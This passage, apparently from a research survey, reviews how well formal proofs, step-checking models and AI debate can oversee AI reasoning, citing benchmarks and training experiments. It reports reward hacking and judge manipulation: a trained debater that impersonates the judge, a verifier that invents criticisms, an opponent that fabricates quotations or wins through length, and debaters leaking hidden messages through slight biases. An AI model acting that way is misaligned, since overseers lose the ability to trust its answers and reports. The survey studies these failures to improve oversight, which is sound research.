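Writing a formal proof can take a lot of work, but checking it takes computer time and almost no human time. If the check requires too much computation for the judge, a protocol like Kilian's can prove in a short exchange that the checker accepted the proof. Similar systems are already widely used.

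A person still has to check the formal statement. *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* (Popular AI, 2026) makes this point about the refutation. Lean confirms that the proof establishes the statement, but it can't check whether the statement expresses what was meant. For example, a programmer might ask for a proof that a sorting program always returns its output in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies that statement, because the programmer forgot to require that the output contain the same items as the input. Checking the proof won't reveal this omission.

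A formal statement can also be narrower than people assume when they read only that something has been "verified". Suppose someone proves that single-threaded programs built from a software library can't crash with a memory error on any input of up to 1,000 characters. This is a strong guarantee, since testing could cover only a tiny share of those inputs. But it doesn't cover longer inputs or programs with several threads, and a program that never crashes can still give wrong answers.

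In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider compared OpenAI's Lean statement with the intended result and found that it states the result correctly, but with a weaker bound than the paper's main theorem. The weaker bound is still subexponential, so the machine-checked version is enough to refute the exponential time hypothesis (ETH). The stronger bound still depends on the written proof.

Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026), citing Anthropic's paper, reports that AI models compared the Lean proof with the printed one. Other instances of the models that had written the Lean proof also reviewed it. Lean would reject any invalid step they overlooked, but it wouldn't detect a shared misreading of the printed theorem.

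A correct statement can also mean less in practice than people expect. Szeider calculated that the algorithm behind OpenAI's strongest bound tries every possibility unless the input has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, far more than the roughly 2^266 atoms in the observable universe. The result matters for theory, but this algorithm won't speed up any computation that people could run.

Formal proof therefore reduces a person's task from checking a million steps to checking whether a statement and its definitions capture what people meant. A person may be able to do that in an afternoon. But the proof's usefulness depends on the answer, and there is often no independent evidence to combine. For the caffeine review, the method can check the statistics but not the judgements about flaws, since nobody has a formal definition of a clear flaw.

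### Models that prove their own answers

In 2024 Amit, Goldwasser, Paradise and Rothblum introduced self-proving models, which give an answer and then prove it to a verifier through an interactive proof. Suppose a model outputs 101 as the greatest common divisor of 10403 and 9797. It can also give the equation 101 = 17 × 9797 − 16 × 10403. The verifier checks this equation and confirms that 101 divides both numbers. Any common divisor of the two numbers must also divide the right-hand side, which equals 101, so no common divisor can be larger.

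Chen and colleagues explain that the two guarantees differ in strength. Soundness has its usual meaning, so the verifier will almost never accept a wrong answer, even from a model trained to deceive it. Completeness holds only on average over some distribution of questions, so the model may fail to prove some correct answers, particularly on unusual questions.

Amplification gives the user an answer without checked steps. A self-proving model has to prove each answer to a verifier. Because the user can discard any answer whose proof fails, they need to trust only the verifier and not the model's training.

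The method requires a question that already has an interactive proof. One exists for common divisors but not for the quality of trial 212. Chen and colleagues' protocols extend such proofs to some computations that include human judgements, but someone would still have to train a model to use them. UK AISI lists the basic questions as open, including how best to train a prover, which problems allow guarantees, and how closely those problems resemble the ones people want AI systems to solve.

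## How accurately do people and AI systems judge single steps?

If a computer can't check a step mechanically, a person has to judge it or a model has to predict how a person would judge it. Li and colleagues' sampling protocol has trouble even when the person misjudges one leaf in a hundred. In experiments so far, both people and models have made mistakes far more often than that.

### People who see one step each

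Ought (2020), in *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*, tested whether people can judge an argument together when each sees only one step. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. Either way, the expert supported the claim with subclaims, and each subclaim with quotations from the review. A second expert added quotations that counted against each step.

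Each judge saw one step, without the review or the rest of the argument, and said how likely it was to hold. At least four people judged every step, and a claim counted as true only if all its steps passed. The analysis covered 49 arguments, 24 for true claims and 25 for false ones, with about four steps each.

Judges who saw only the claim did no better than guessing. Judging the steps gave the right verdict on 34 of the 49 arguments, or 69 per cent. This method accepted only one false claim, but it rejected 14 of the 24 true ones. Ought chose the pass mark after seeing the data, and three other settings gave accuracies between 55 and 67 per cent. Rejecting every claim would have been right 51 per cent of the time.

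The best setting in effect let the most sceptical judge decide. People's estimates for the same step varied widely, and for most steps the average was above 50 per cent even when the claim was false.

Ought's judges often failed to notice missing evidence. One argument concluded that a reviewer was glad a film's political message had spread around the world despite a ban in China. Its subclaims were that the reviewer discussed the film's politics and was excited that the film was spreading. But the reviewer was excited because of the film's artistic treatment of history. Li and colleagues assume that people easily spot an invalid split like this, but Ought's judges overlooked this one. The second expert couldn't point it out, because the rules allowed only quotations.

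The experiment was small, and Ought's own staff wrote the claims and arguments, so it is weak evidence of how well careful reviewers would judge a real justification. Still, people found these steps hard to judge even though they were only a few sentences long.

The judges in Barnes and Christiano's physics debates needed much finer judgement. In one honest argument tree, the largest disagreement at any leaf was between about 100 per cent and 96 per cent. Suppose Alice gives a true claim 99.9 per cent and Bob gives it 96 per cent, and the judge scores them with logarithms, a standard way to reward accurate probabilities. A judge who believes the claim with probability p should favour Alice only if

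p × ln(0.999/0.96) + (1 − p) × ln(0.001/0.04) > 0,

which requires p to be above about 98.9 per cent. A judge who is 95 per cent sure that the claim is true should therefore side with Bob. Barnes and Christiano thought it probably unreasonable to expect 99 per cent confidence from their judges.

### Finding the first wrong step

Mathematics gives a cleaner test for AI systems, because experts can usually agree on which step of a solution is wrong. In 2023 Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI helped popularise process supervision, which gives a model feedback on every step of a solution, not just the final answer. Feedback on the answer alone would reward a model for wrong steps that led to a right answer. ProcessBench, released in 2024, tests whether a model can identify the first wrong step in a solution or recognise that there is none. Most of its problems have a single final answer, which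 a model may remember from training.

*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) is a harder version of this test. It contains 200 solutions that GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote to recent olympiad-level problems, most of which ask for a proof. Mathematicians spent over 500 hours marking the 1,860 steps and found 42 per cent of them wrong. A specialised checking model that had scored 78 out of 100 on ProcessBench scored 37 on Hard2Verify.

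GPT-5 was the best of the 29 models at judging single steps, with an accuracy of 87 per cent (the average of its accuracy on correct steps and on wrong ones). It was right about the first wrong step 71 per cent of the time, or 77 per cent when it had to give a verdict on every step. Weak models failed by approving almost every step, an extreme form of the leniency Ought saw in people. GPT-4.1's scores imply that it accepted about 98 per cent of the correct steps but caught only about 14 per cent of the wrong ones.

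*FaithSieve* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well newer models check 350 olympiad-style proofs written by the older GPT-4o. The table shows the percentage of proofs that each checker judged correctly.

| Checker | Is the proof valid? | If not, which step fails first? (valid proofs included) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 88.3 | 72.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.1 | 71.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.9 | 70.9 |
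| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 71.1 | 48.0 |
| GPT-5.4 with FaithSieve | 93.7 | 81.4 |

For 16 per cent of the proofs, GPT-5.4 correctly marked the proof as invalid but picked the wrong step. If Bob did this under rules that require him to name one step, he would lose unless that step also contained a mistake. Nobody had tried to hide the errors in these proofs.

FaithSieve, the system in the last row, splits each step into smaller ones and looks for the earliest one that seems suspicious. It then translates the claims around that point into Lean or plain arithmetic, and counts the result only if the translation passes a check that it means the same as the original. Its accuracy at finding the first wrong step fell to 61 per cent without the splitting. It fell to 71 per cent without the translation check, slightly worse than simply asking GPT-5.4.

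Research mathematics is harder still to check. In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026) collected 100 papers whose authors had later corrected an error. GPT-5.4 mini missed about 40 per cent of the known errors even after eight attempts. The researchers also tested models on 16 AI-written research proofs in which expert referees had found 24 errors. The stronger GPT-5.5 found 54 per cent of these errors in one attempt, and 66 per cent when it first rewrote each proof as separate modules, each with its own premises and conclusion, and checked them one at a time. Newer models probably do better, but these results suggest that a checker of a given strength finds more errors when the steps are smaller.

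### Checking the criticism

A checker can also reach the right verdict for a bad reason. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) encountered this in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, when they trained a verifier to list the problems in a proof and score it 0, 0.5 or 1. The reward depended on how close the score came to an expert's, so the verifier could earn full reward on a flawed proof by giving the right score and listing problems that weren't there.

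To prevent this, they trained a meta-verifier on experts' ratings of the verifier's criticisms. It judges whether the problems described in a criticism exist and whether they justify the score. They multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating, so an accurate score with an invented criticism received little reward. The average rating of the criticisms rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the scores stayed as accurate as before. These ratings came from the meta-verifier, so part of the gain may only show that the verifier had learned to write criticisms that the meta-verifier rates highly.

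In the last two rounds of training, the verifier and meta-verifier replaced human graders. The verifier reviewed each new proof several times, and a criticism counted only if most runs of the meta-verifier confirmed it. A proof with no confirmed criticisms got full marks. According to Shao and colleagues, these marks agreed well with experts' judgements.

The finished model both writes and checks proofs. On the hardest problems, it revised a pool of candidate proofs until one passed all of its own 64 reviews or it reached 16 rounds. Human experts then graded the best proofs. The model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90.

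Debate also relies on criticisms being easier to check than to find. But the meta-verifier, though it sees the proof, is only asked to judge the criticisms. It can reject an invented error, but it isn't asked to look for a real one that every review missed. The automatic grading gives a proof with such an error full marks, and the next verifier learns to approve similar proofs.

### Which errors does repetition remove?

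Passing 64 reviews is much stronger evidence than passing one only if the reviews can fail independently. Voting reduces random errors, such as a tired rater misreading a table, because they vary from one attempt to the next. Systematic errors recur on every attempt, so voting doesn't remove them. If all raters wrongly believe that a 30 per cent dropout rate is harmless, a hundred of them will still miss the flaw in trial 212.

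*Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, 2026) measured models' consistency separately from their accuracy by asking for three verdicts on each proof. Small open models were at most about 10 points less accurate than the leading ones, but up to 25 points less likely to give the same verdict all three times. Repeating the check should help most with inconsistent models like these.

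Repeating a check has had mixed results in practice. Pandit and colleagues took majority votes over up to 16 quick verdicts from the small model gpt-oss-20B, and its score on single steps hardly changed. Letting it reason for longer raised the score from 60 to 71. Barkallah and colleagues flagged a step if any of eight runs marked it wrong, which caught about 90 per cent of the wrong steps in Hard2Verify but raised more false alarms. On the refereed research proofs, repeating the plain check found almost no further errors, so GPT-5.5 was missing mostly the same ones each time.

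Naik and colleagues found two common failures when models accepted flawed proofs. Some models repeated the faulty reasoning, and others filled a gap in the proof with their own argument. One of the researchers' prompts uses the second tendency by telling the model to repair the proof and then reject it if the repair was substantial. Twelve prompts together caught nearly all of 140 errors, while the strictest alone caught 108.

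Some of these prompts also rejected more than a third of correct proofs. The final version therefore used a less strict mix of twelve calls and accepted a proof if at least eight approved it. On one set of proofs, this raised the accuracy of the open model Qwen3.5-35B from 75.5 to 85.2 per cent. Varying the prompt seems to catch some errors that repeating the same one would miss.

### When people share a mistake

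New prompts don't help if the people who set the standard are wrong. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues point out in *Confirmation Bias* that evaluators' biases can produce systematic errors in scalable oversight. Irving's *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* proposes a rule that requires the argument of one debater, Alice, to survive such errors. He assumes that people are wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions, and that nobody knows which ones. The other debater, Bob, may overrule the human answers to any questions he chooses, up to that fraction. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win exactly when her argument survives every choice Bob could make.

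Suppose the only questions are whether each of 99 trials supports caffeine, and ε is 10 per cent, so Bob can overrule nine answers. If 66 trials support Alice, she still has 57 and keeps her majority, but she loses it if only 50 support her. Chen and colleagues later required similar robustness for spot-checking.

Bob can't write out a decision for every possible question, so a saved copy of him decides each question as it comes up. The judge tests the copy on random questions to check that it doesn't overrule too many.

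It is hard to decide which questions ε refers to. If it refers to all the questions people normally answer, the 99 trials are a tiny share, so Bob could overrule every one and Alice would lose however good her evidence was. A commenter made a similar objection. If ε refers instead to the questions debaters put to people, developers can observe those questions, but trained debaters may steer towards strange ones, which people get wrong far more often than usual.

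Nobody can measure ε directly where the true answers are unknown. A reply in the comments suggested comparing ordinary answers with those of larger, more expert teams. Another option was to raise ε until the system stops making progress and then lower it a little, but this sets ε by what allows progress rather than by what is safe. As a simpler precaution, UK AISI limits its safety case sketch to questions about AI research, where it expects people to have less systematic bias, and leaves out value judgements.

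### Do different models make different mistakes?

Several AI checkers could make up for one another's blind spots if their errors were independent. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, which is close to judging a step of an argument. The majority view of 100 people counted as the right answer. If k judges' errors have an average correlation of φ, the judges are worth

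k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent votes. On the main dataset φ was 0.39, so the nine models were worth about 2.2 votes, and no number of similar models could be worth more than about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 91 per cent of the time. Nine independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right more than 99.9 per cent of the time.

Kim and colleagues report in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) that models make more similar errors when they are related, and also when they are more accurate. Two models from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same wrong answer to 99.9 per cent of the questions that both got wrong. If this pattern continues, models will have a larger proportion of their mistakes in common as they improve.

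How much does it help to pick a checker from another family? Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, start from a formula for the chance that two checkers both accept a false claim:

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

Here p₁ and p₂ are the rates at which each checker accepts false claims, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. If both rates are 20 per cent and the errors are independent, 4 per cent of false claims get past both checkers. One of their methods gave an average correlation of 0.36 within families and 0.26 across them, which raises the share to 9.8 per cent for a pair from the same family and 8.2 per cent for a mixed pair. If the second checker came from the same family but accepted only 10 per cent of false claims, the share would fall to 6.3 per cent. In this example, a more accurate second checker helps more than one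 from a different family.

Their measurements on 15 open models agree with this. Choosing a model from a different family changed the rate of shared errors by at most about one percentage point, and did not always lower it. The rate for individual pairs of models ranged from 0.5 to 29 per cent. The family comparison used the models' internal activity instead of their written verdicts, and the claims were fixed statements, so the exact figures may not carry over to steps in a debate.

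Developers can find some errors that two models share, even without knowing the right answer, by checking whether the models contradict themselves. If both models accept that 61 is smaller than 72 and also that 61 is larger than 72, both have made a mistake. But if both accept only the false statement, this check can't distinguish them from two models that are both right.

A model may judge its own work more leniently than other models' work. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 93 per cent of the correct steps in its own Hard2Verify solutions, compared with 85 per cent in GPT-5's, and it caught a smaller share of the errors in its own solutions than in any other model's. GPT-5 also had the most trouble with Gemini's errors, so some of them may have been harder to spot.

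In prover-estimator debate, Irving wants Alice and Bob to be the same model or similar ones, so that Alice can't hide a flaw she knows about. This guards against lies but not honest mistakes. If Alice sincerely misjudges trial 212, a Bob from the same family is more likely than an unrelated model to misjudge it too, in which case neither will point out the mistake to the judge.

Training can make a checker's blind spots matter more. Researchers at UK AISI argue in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) that optimisation concentrates an AI system's mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch. The same should happen with an AI checker, because a model trained against the checker unlearns the errors the checker catches and keeps the ones it misses. GPT-5.4's 72 per cent was for proofs by a model that hadn't been trained against it, and GPT-5.4 would probably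 do worse on proofs by one that had.

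## What happens when language models are made to debate?

The proofs in the step-checking tests contained honest mistakes, but a debater may be trying to make the judge accept an error. Since 2023 researchers have tested whether having an opponent helps the judge, mostly by counting how often the judge picks the right answer. They have rarely measured whether the opponent finds the false step.

### Debates about a hidden story

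In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Michael, Mahdi and colleagues asked judges questions about science-fiction stories that the judges weren't allowed to read. The multiple-choice questions came from QuALITY, a dataset that tests reading of long texts. Two debaters who had the story argued for different answers, one right and one wrong, and could show the judge short quotations, which the software marked as genuine. Most debaters were students on New York University's debate team. For comparison, the researchers also ran consultancies, in which the judge questioned a single expert who had to defend the wrong answer half the time.

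The judges were right after 84 per cent of the human debates and 74 per cent of the human consultancies. When GPT-4 replaced the human experts, debate no longer had an advantage: judges were right after 78 per cent of debates and 80 per cent of consultancies. GPT-4 quoted less of the story than people did, often repeated quotations, and was worse at answering its opponent's points.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, got better results from language models on the same kind of question. GPT-4 Turbo wrote 16 versions of each argument, and the system kept the one it rated most persuasive. Human judges were right 88 per cent of the time with debate, 78 per cent with consultancy and 60 per cent with no help. Model judges were right 76, 54 and 48 per cent of the time, respectively.

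More persuasive debaters also made the judges more accurate, because persuasiveness helped the side with the right answer more. In consultancy, greater persuasiveness made the judges less accurate. These results support Irving and colleagues' claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, at least for disputes that a genuine quotation can settle. Khan and colleagues point out that without verified quotations, a debater could invent a story in which the wrong answer was right.

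In both experiments, the judge needed help because the text was hidden from them, but Bob had read it. The stories in the first experiment averaged about 28,000 characters, perhaps twenty minutes of reading, so an honest Bob could search the whole text for the passage that refuted Alice. Debates about a hidden story therefore test whether Bob can pass on what he knows, not whether he could find the false step in an obfuscated argument.

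The human debates were about short stories, yet in 46 per cent of those that ended in a wrong verdict, the honest side had failed to make good use of important evidence. Michael and colleagues expect more skilled debaters to do better, but they concede that their dishonest debaters may have overlooked strategies that would make debate fail.

### Debates where nothing is hidden

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, compared debate with other methods on nine tasks, using 128 questions from each and about five million model calls. Only three tasks included a text that the debaters could read and the judge could not. In the other six, which included maths, logic and science questions, the judge saw everything the debaters saw but was usually a weaker model.

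Debate beat consultancy on every task, but Kenton and colleagues consider this a weak test because the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time. Debate also passed the harder test of beating a judge who answers alone when the text was hidden from the judge. On other tasks, it gave a small advantage or none.

In another version of the experiment, the AI chose which answer to defend. Arguing alone, it was as convincing when it chose the wrong answer as when it chose the right one. When an opponent argued against it, the judge was much better at noticing wrong choices and slightly worse at accepting right ones.

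*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) studies when adding an opponent helps the judge. One debater wrote a program or solved a visual puzzle, a second debater said whether it agreed with the answer, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was correct. Adding the second debater improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points out of 100 for three of the five pairs of models, and made no difference for the other two.

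Bob helped when he was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and when the judge checked what he said. One judge he didn't help was gpt-oss-20B, a small open model from OpenAI. In a sample of its correct verdicts, it did its own checking 67 to 82 per cent of the time without Bob, but only 16 to 31 per cent with him. It tended to summarise his objection instead of testing it. Elasky and colleagues treat this explanation as a hypothesis because they had only five pairs.

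Nearly all the improvement came from Bob's first criticism, and later rounds added nothing. Those rounds didn't split the disputed claim into smaller ones, so this result isn't evidence against narrowing a dispute down to one step.

People have also judged debates without a hidden text. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate claims about obscure topics in science and technology, such as the history of supersonic airliners. About half the judges started with a false belief about the topic. Debate raised human accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent, while a lone consultant didn't help. Among model judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 78.9 per cent, a drop that may be due to chance.

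An accuracy of 57.6 per cent is 7.6 points above what a coin toss would give and far below the 90 per cent that Barnes and Christiano wanted from their judges. In a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post about prover-estimator debate, Barnes argued that experiments should test whether judges get the right answer very reliably. Beating a baseline by a statistically significant margin is a much weaker result. Carro and colleagues did better by combining several judges in a weighted vote, but the groups still got about a third of the questions wrong.

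### Training debaters to win

The language models in these experiments didn't learn from winning or losing, as the debaters in Irving and colleagues' proposal would.

Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, trained a model by having it debate copies of itself about QuALITY stories, with the text again hidden from the judge. The debate training raised the judge's accuracy by 4 percentage points. They first trained the judge to be better calibrated because an AI judge in earlier work had accepted the consultant's answer about 90 per cent of the time, as Julian Michael explains in the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*.

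In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style maths problems. (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, where a model's verdicts supply the reward.) Alice wrote a solution and Bob wrote a short criticism. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, acted as judge and voted eight times on whether Alice's final answer was right. Alice's reward was the share of votes in her favour, and Bob's was the rest. The judge stayed the same throughout, and the researchers used the true answers only to measure progress.

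When Alice trained without Bob, she learned to fool the judge. Less than a third of the way through training, about 90 per cent of her solutions contained text that impersonated the judge or a critic. Her reward kept rising while her accuracy fell. Her accuracy peaked at 72.6 per cent without Bob and 74.7 per cent with him, and with Bob it stayed close to that peak. When the researchers trained her on the true answers instead, it peaked at 77.3 per cent.

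This is the strongest evidence so far that training through debate can work, but it is more about checking answers than checking steps. If Alice's answer was right, the correct verdict was in her favour even if she had reached it through a false step, so Bob could find a real error and still correctly lose. A judge who saw the error still had to work out whether the answer was right, perhaps by solving the whole problem. Under the 2023 protocol for written-out justifications, the judge would have had to check only the step Bob named.

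Bob's behaviour also shows why the judge has to check his objections. Early in training he often conceded that Alice was right, but by the end he rarely did, even when he was instructed to confirm correct solutions. In some objections he identified steps she had skipped, but in others he quibbled about the wording of the problem. When the researchers weakened the judge by preventing it from reasoning at length, Bob made up quotations and accused Alice of misreading the question. Letting Alice reply made the weakened judge more reliable but made no difference with the stronger one.

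In early trials without a word limit, Bob won almost every debate by writing at great length. Kenton and colleagues think debaters will probably learn to exploit the judge unless the rules restrain them. Limits of up to 150 words stopped Bob from winning through length, but they also leave him little room to explain a subtle error. In a separate test, the researchers trained Bob using the true answers. He learned to recognise wrong solutions, but was slow to learn how to convince the judge of the truth. The judge may therefore have limited Bob's performance more than his ability to spot mistakes did.

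Kenton and colleagues compare their result with a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues. Alice's answers also became more accurate in that experiment, but Bob learned to win with spurious criticisms. So debate can improve a model's answers while making the debates less reliable. That may be acceptable to a developer who wants a better model, but not to someone who wants to know whether a particular justification holds.

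In 2026, the research group Arcadia Alignment tried a substitute for training that takes less compute. It had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 50 solutions to each question and 50 criticisms of each solution, then worked out what would happen if each side chose whatever the judge liked best. On coding problems and Lean proofs, choosing solutions this way made them less accurate. Adding criticisms largely fixed this, but choosing the most effective ones gave little or no further benefit.

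A full set of solutions, criticisms and replies cost about $500 per question. The experiment therefore covered only 28 questions, and Arcadia Alignment says it can't rule out a small effect. To save money, Arcadia also gave the debaters no private reasoning, so Bob often announced several flaws and withdrew them before he found a real one. By then the judge had good reason to distrust him.

### The first attempt to train prover-estimator debate

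None of these experiments had the debaters keep splitting a claim until the judge could settle one small part. Guan and Hou tried this in 2026 with prover-estimator debate, where Bob assigns probabilities to Alice's subclaims and she picks the one to pursue. Both debaters started as copies of Llama-3.2-1B, a model with about one billion parameters. They debated whether a given answer to a QuALITY question was correct. Larger models, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, served as the human-judgement oracle.

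Training repeated these steps up to 100 times:

1. Alice and Bob hold three debates about each claim in a batch.
2. The oracle's verdicts provide a label, true or false, for each subclaim.
3. Bob trains to reduce his Brier score, which is (y − p)² for each subclaim. Here p is his probability, and y is 1 if the subclaim is true and 0 if it is false.
4. On every fifth round, Alice trains by reinforcement learning to increase her reward, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

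Bob could get a Brier score of 0.25 by always answering 50 per cent. His score should have fallen steadily if he was learning anything useful, but it fluctuated throughout, and his accuracy stayed around 60 per cent. Alice's average reward was mostly negative, and the KL divergence, which measures how far her behaviour had moved from the original model's, hardly changed.

Models with three and eight billion parameters did no better. In a sample debate with the three-billion-parameter model, Alice's subclaims were barely related to the claims they were meant to support. Bob gave probabilities near 50 per cent at every level, even though he had access to the story.

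Guan and Hou conclude that the incentives in the theory don't translate into strategies that models can learn by ordinary training. They say the debaters either exploit Bob's weaknesses or collapse into uninformative play, and they call this failure structural rather than a result of small scale. The sample debate clearly shows uninformative play, but Alice's low reward is hard to reconcile with successful exploitation. Her flat KL divergence also suggests that she learned almost nothing from her 100 rounds, which included only about 20 updates, so the experiment is weak evidence about the equilibrium that training would eventually reach.

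The size of the models could explain much of this. A model that can't write a relevant subclaim gets little useful feedback about which subclaims earn reward. The result from the eight-billion-parameter model counts somewhat against this explanation, but that model is still small, and its training ran for only 120 rounds. Guan and Hou list model size and computing power among the likely reasons for the lack of learning.

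Guan and Hou also used different rewards from the theorem's, which depend on whether Bob's estimates are consistent from one round to the next. They scored Bob against the oracle's labels and rewarded Alice partly for reaching correct answers. These rewards give both debaters more direct information about the truth, which should have made learning easier. But training with them doesn't test whether the game's own incentives lead to honesty, and it requires an oracle that can label the subclaims, which isn't available for an obfuscated argument.

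Brown-Cohen and Irving had warned that the protocol as written might be too restrictive to train, and listed the features an experiment should try to keep. Guan and Hou kept Alice's choice of path and updated Bob more often than Alice, but didn't keep the reward based on Bob's consistency.

Reading questions may not have stable breakdowns either. The answer to why a character lied might depend on one line of dialogue, with no independent clues to support it. Guan and Hou tried to reflect the stability condition by having the oracle check each smallest claim several times and take a majority vote. This makes the verdict on each claim more reliable, but the answer can still depend on a single claim.

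The study is therefore good evidence that fine-tuning a small model on a version of this game doesn't readily work, but weak evidence of a basic mismatch between the theory and training. It also can't show whether the protocol handles obfuscated arguments, because the trees were shallow and the researchers didn't plant any hidden flaws.

### Which of the theorems' conditions did the experiments meet?

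The theorems about narrowing a dispute apply only when the debaters are well trained and the judge can rule on one small claim at the end. The table compares the experiments on these conditions.

| Experiment | Why the judge needed help | Did the models train by debating? | What the final verdict was about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | Hidden story | No | The whole answer |
| Khan and colleagues | Hidden story | No, but the system selected persuasive arguments | The whole answer |
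| Kenton and colleagues (2024) | Hidden text in three tasks, usually a weaker model in six | No | The whole answer |
| Arnesen and colleagues | Hidden story | Yes | The whole answer |
| Elasky and colleagues | Weaker model | No | The whole answer |
| Carro and colleagues | Little knowledge of the topic, or a weaker model | No | The whole answer |
| Arcadia Alignment | Weaker model | No, but selection stood in for training | The whole answer |
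| Kenton and colleagues (2026) | Weaker model | Yes | The whole answer |
| Guan and Hou | It didn't, as the oracle was stronger than the debaters | Yes, with little effect | One small claim |

The 2026 maths experiment came closest to well-trained play. After about 40 per cent of training, later versions of Alice and Bob no longer did consistently better against fixed opponents. Training had probably stabilised, but this doesn't establish an equilibrium, since either debater might have had a better strategy that training never found. The judge was also much less reliable than the theorems assume, as Bob's success with long or invented criticisms shows.

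Only Guan and Hou's debates narrowed to a small claim, and their debaters hadn't been trained to debate. Nobody has yet combined capable, trained debaters with repeatedly splitting claims into smaller ones. Arcadia Alignment's list of next steps includes protocols that encourage such splitting.

The completeness theorem for prover-estimator debate requires that an honest Alice have a stable argument and be able to answer its subclaims. None of these experiments established this in advance, so when an honest debater lost, it was impossible to tell whether she had played badly or had no argument that the protocol could reward.

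These experiments also didn't give Bob a long false argument with a planted error that the researchers knew about but that was too hard for him to find. In the comments on Brown-Cohen and Irving's 2025 post, Irving said that experiments since the original work on obfuscated arguments had been too underpowered to detect the problem, and that he hoped to build datasets to test for it. The 2026 experiments don't test for it either. Elasky and colleagues say the concern doesn't directly apply to their short debates, and Guan and Hou postpone such tests until training is stable. The best evidence that debaters run into obfuscated arguments still comes from the physics debates between people.

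## What can still go wrong when every step passes?

Suppose Alice claims that caffeine improves learning and supports the claim with two statements. In 66 trials, students who took caffeine got higher exam marks than students who took a placebo, and every trial assigned students to the two groups at random. Both statements are true. But most of the students were regular coffee drinkers, and those on the placebo had to give up coffee for the term. If withdrawal lowered their marks, the trials don't show that caffeine helps anyone learn. Bob has to dispute one of Alice's two statements, and he loses whichever one he picks.

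Barnes and colleagues found that in their early debates between people, the dishonest debater often broke the problem down in the wrong way and then made claims that were individually true but led to the wrong answer. Honest debaters seemed to do worse when they could only attack this breakdown than when they made their own argument. The rules therefore had both sides make a case and let them object to an argument's structure as well as to particular claims.

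Later in 2020, Barnes and Christiano described a more direct remedy. Each round includes an extra question about which answer to the main question is better, given the answers so far. Bob can choose to continue the debate on this question and use it to explain coffee withdrawal.

Someone still has to judge whether the steps support the answer, and Ought's judges failed to notice when the steps didn't. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* also points out that prover-estimator debate has no cross-examination, so Alice can change the meaning of a word from one subclaim to the next, as the dishonest debater did with "the iceberg".

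AI systems that read evidence face the same danger. *Lying with Truths* (2026) studies how correct fragments can combine into a false causal story. *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026) distinguishes the truth of each fragment from what the fragments jointly support and what the reader accepts.

### Messages in an honest debate

A debater can also steer the judge when the answer is right. In an example from Holland and colleagues, Alice has to show that a bridge is unsafe, and it is. She has many true arguments to choose from and picks those that hint at neglected maintenance, which nobody asked about. She wins honestly, but the judge also forms a view about who is to blame.

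Holland and colleagues measure how much a debate reveals about a hidden statement Q, such as "the damage came from neglected maintenance". If V is everything the judge sees, the amount is

I(Q; V) = H(Q) − H(Q | V),

where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits, and everything is conditional on the question under debate. Someone who thinks Q is as likely as not has 1 bit of uncertainty. If the debate leaves them 75 per cent sure, 0.81 bits remain, so the debate has revealed 0.19 bits. The measure covers what a reader could work out from the debate, whether or not the judge notices.

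They apply it to the 2023 protocol for raters who disagree. At each step of that protocol, Alice reports a probability, and the two debaters then draw a "yes" or "no" together. Alice estimates each probability honestly, then adds a small amount Δ if Q is true and subtracts it if Q is false. When the program's K is 1, any Δ below 1/2,400, or about 0.04 percentage points, is too small for an honest Bob to dispute successfully. Alice's chance of winning stays within about 1.3 percentage points of the program's probability of a "yes".

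One such report reveals almost nothing, but the reports are all biased in the same direction. Over T steps the bias shifts the expected number of "yes" answers by ΔT, while random variation in that number grows only with the square root of T. If every true probability is 50 per cent, the reader knows this, and Δ is at its limit, the drawn answers would let the reader guess Q correctly about 55 per cent of the time after the 20,000 judgements in the caffeine review. That rises to 80 per cent after a million steps and to more than 99 per cent after ten million. Holland and colleagues prove that the information grows at least in proportion to Δ²T, until it approaches the limit set by the initial uncertainty about Q. Doubling the number of steps therefore reveals about twice as much, and doubling the bias reveals about four times as much.

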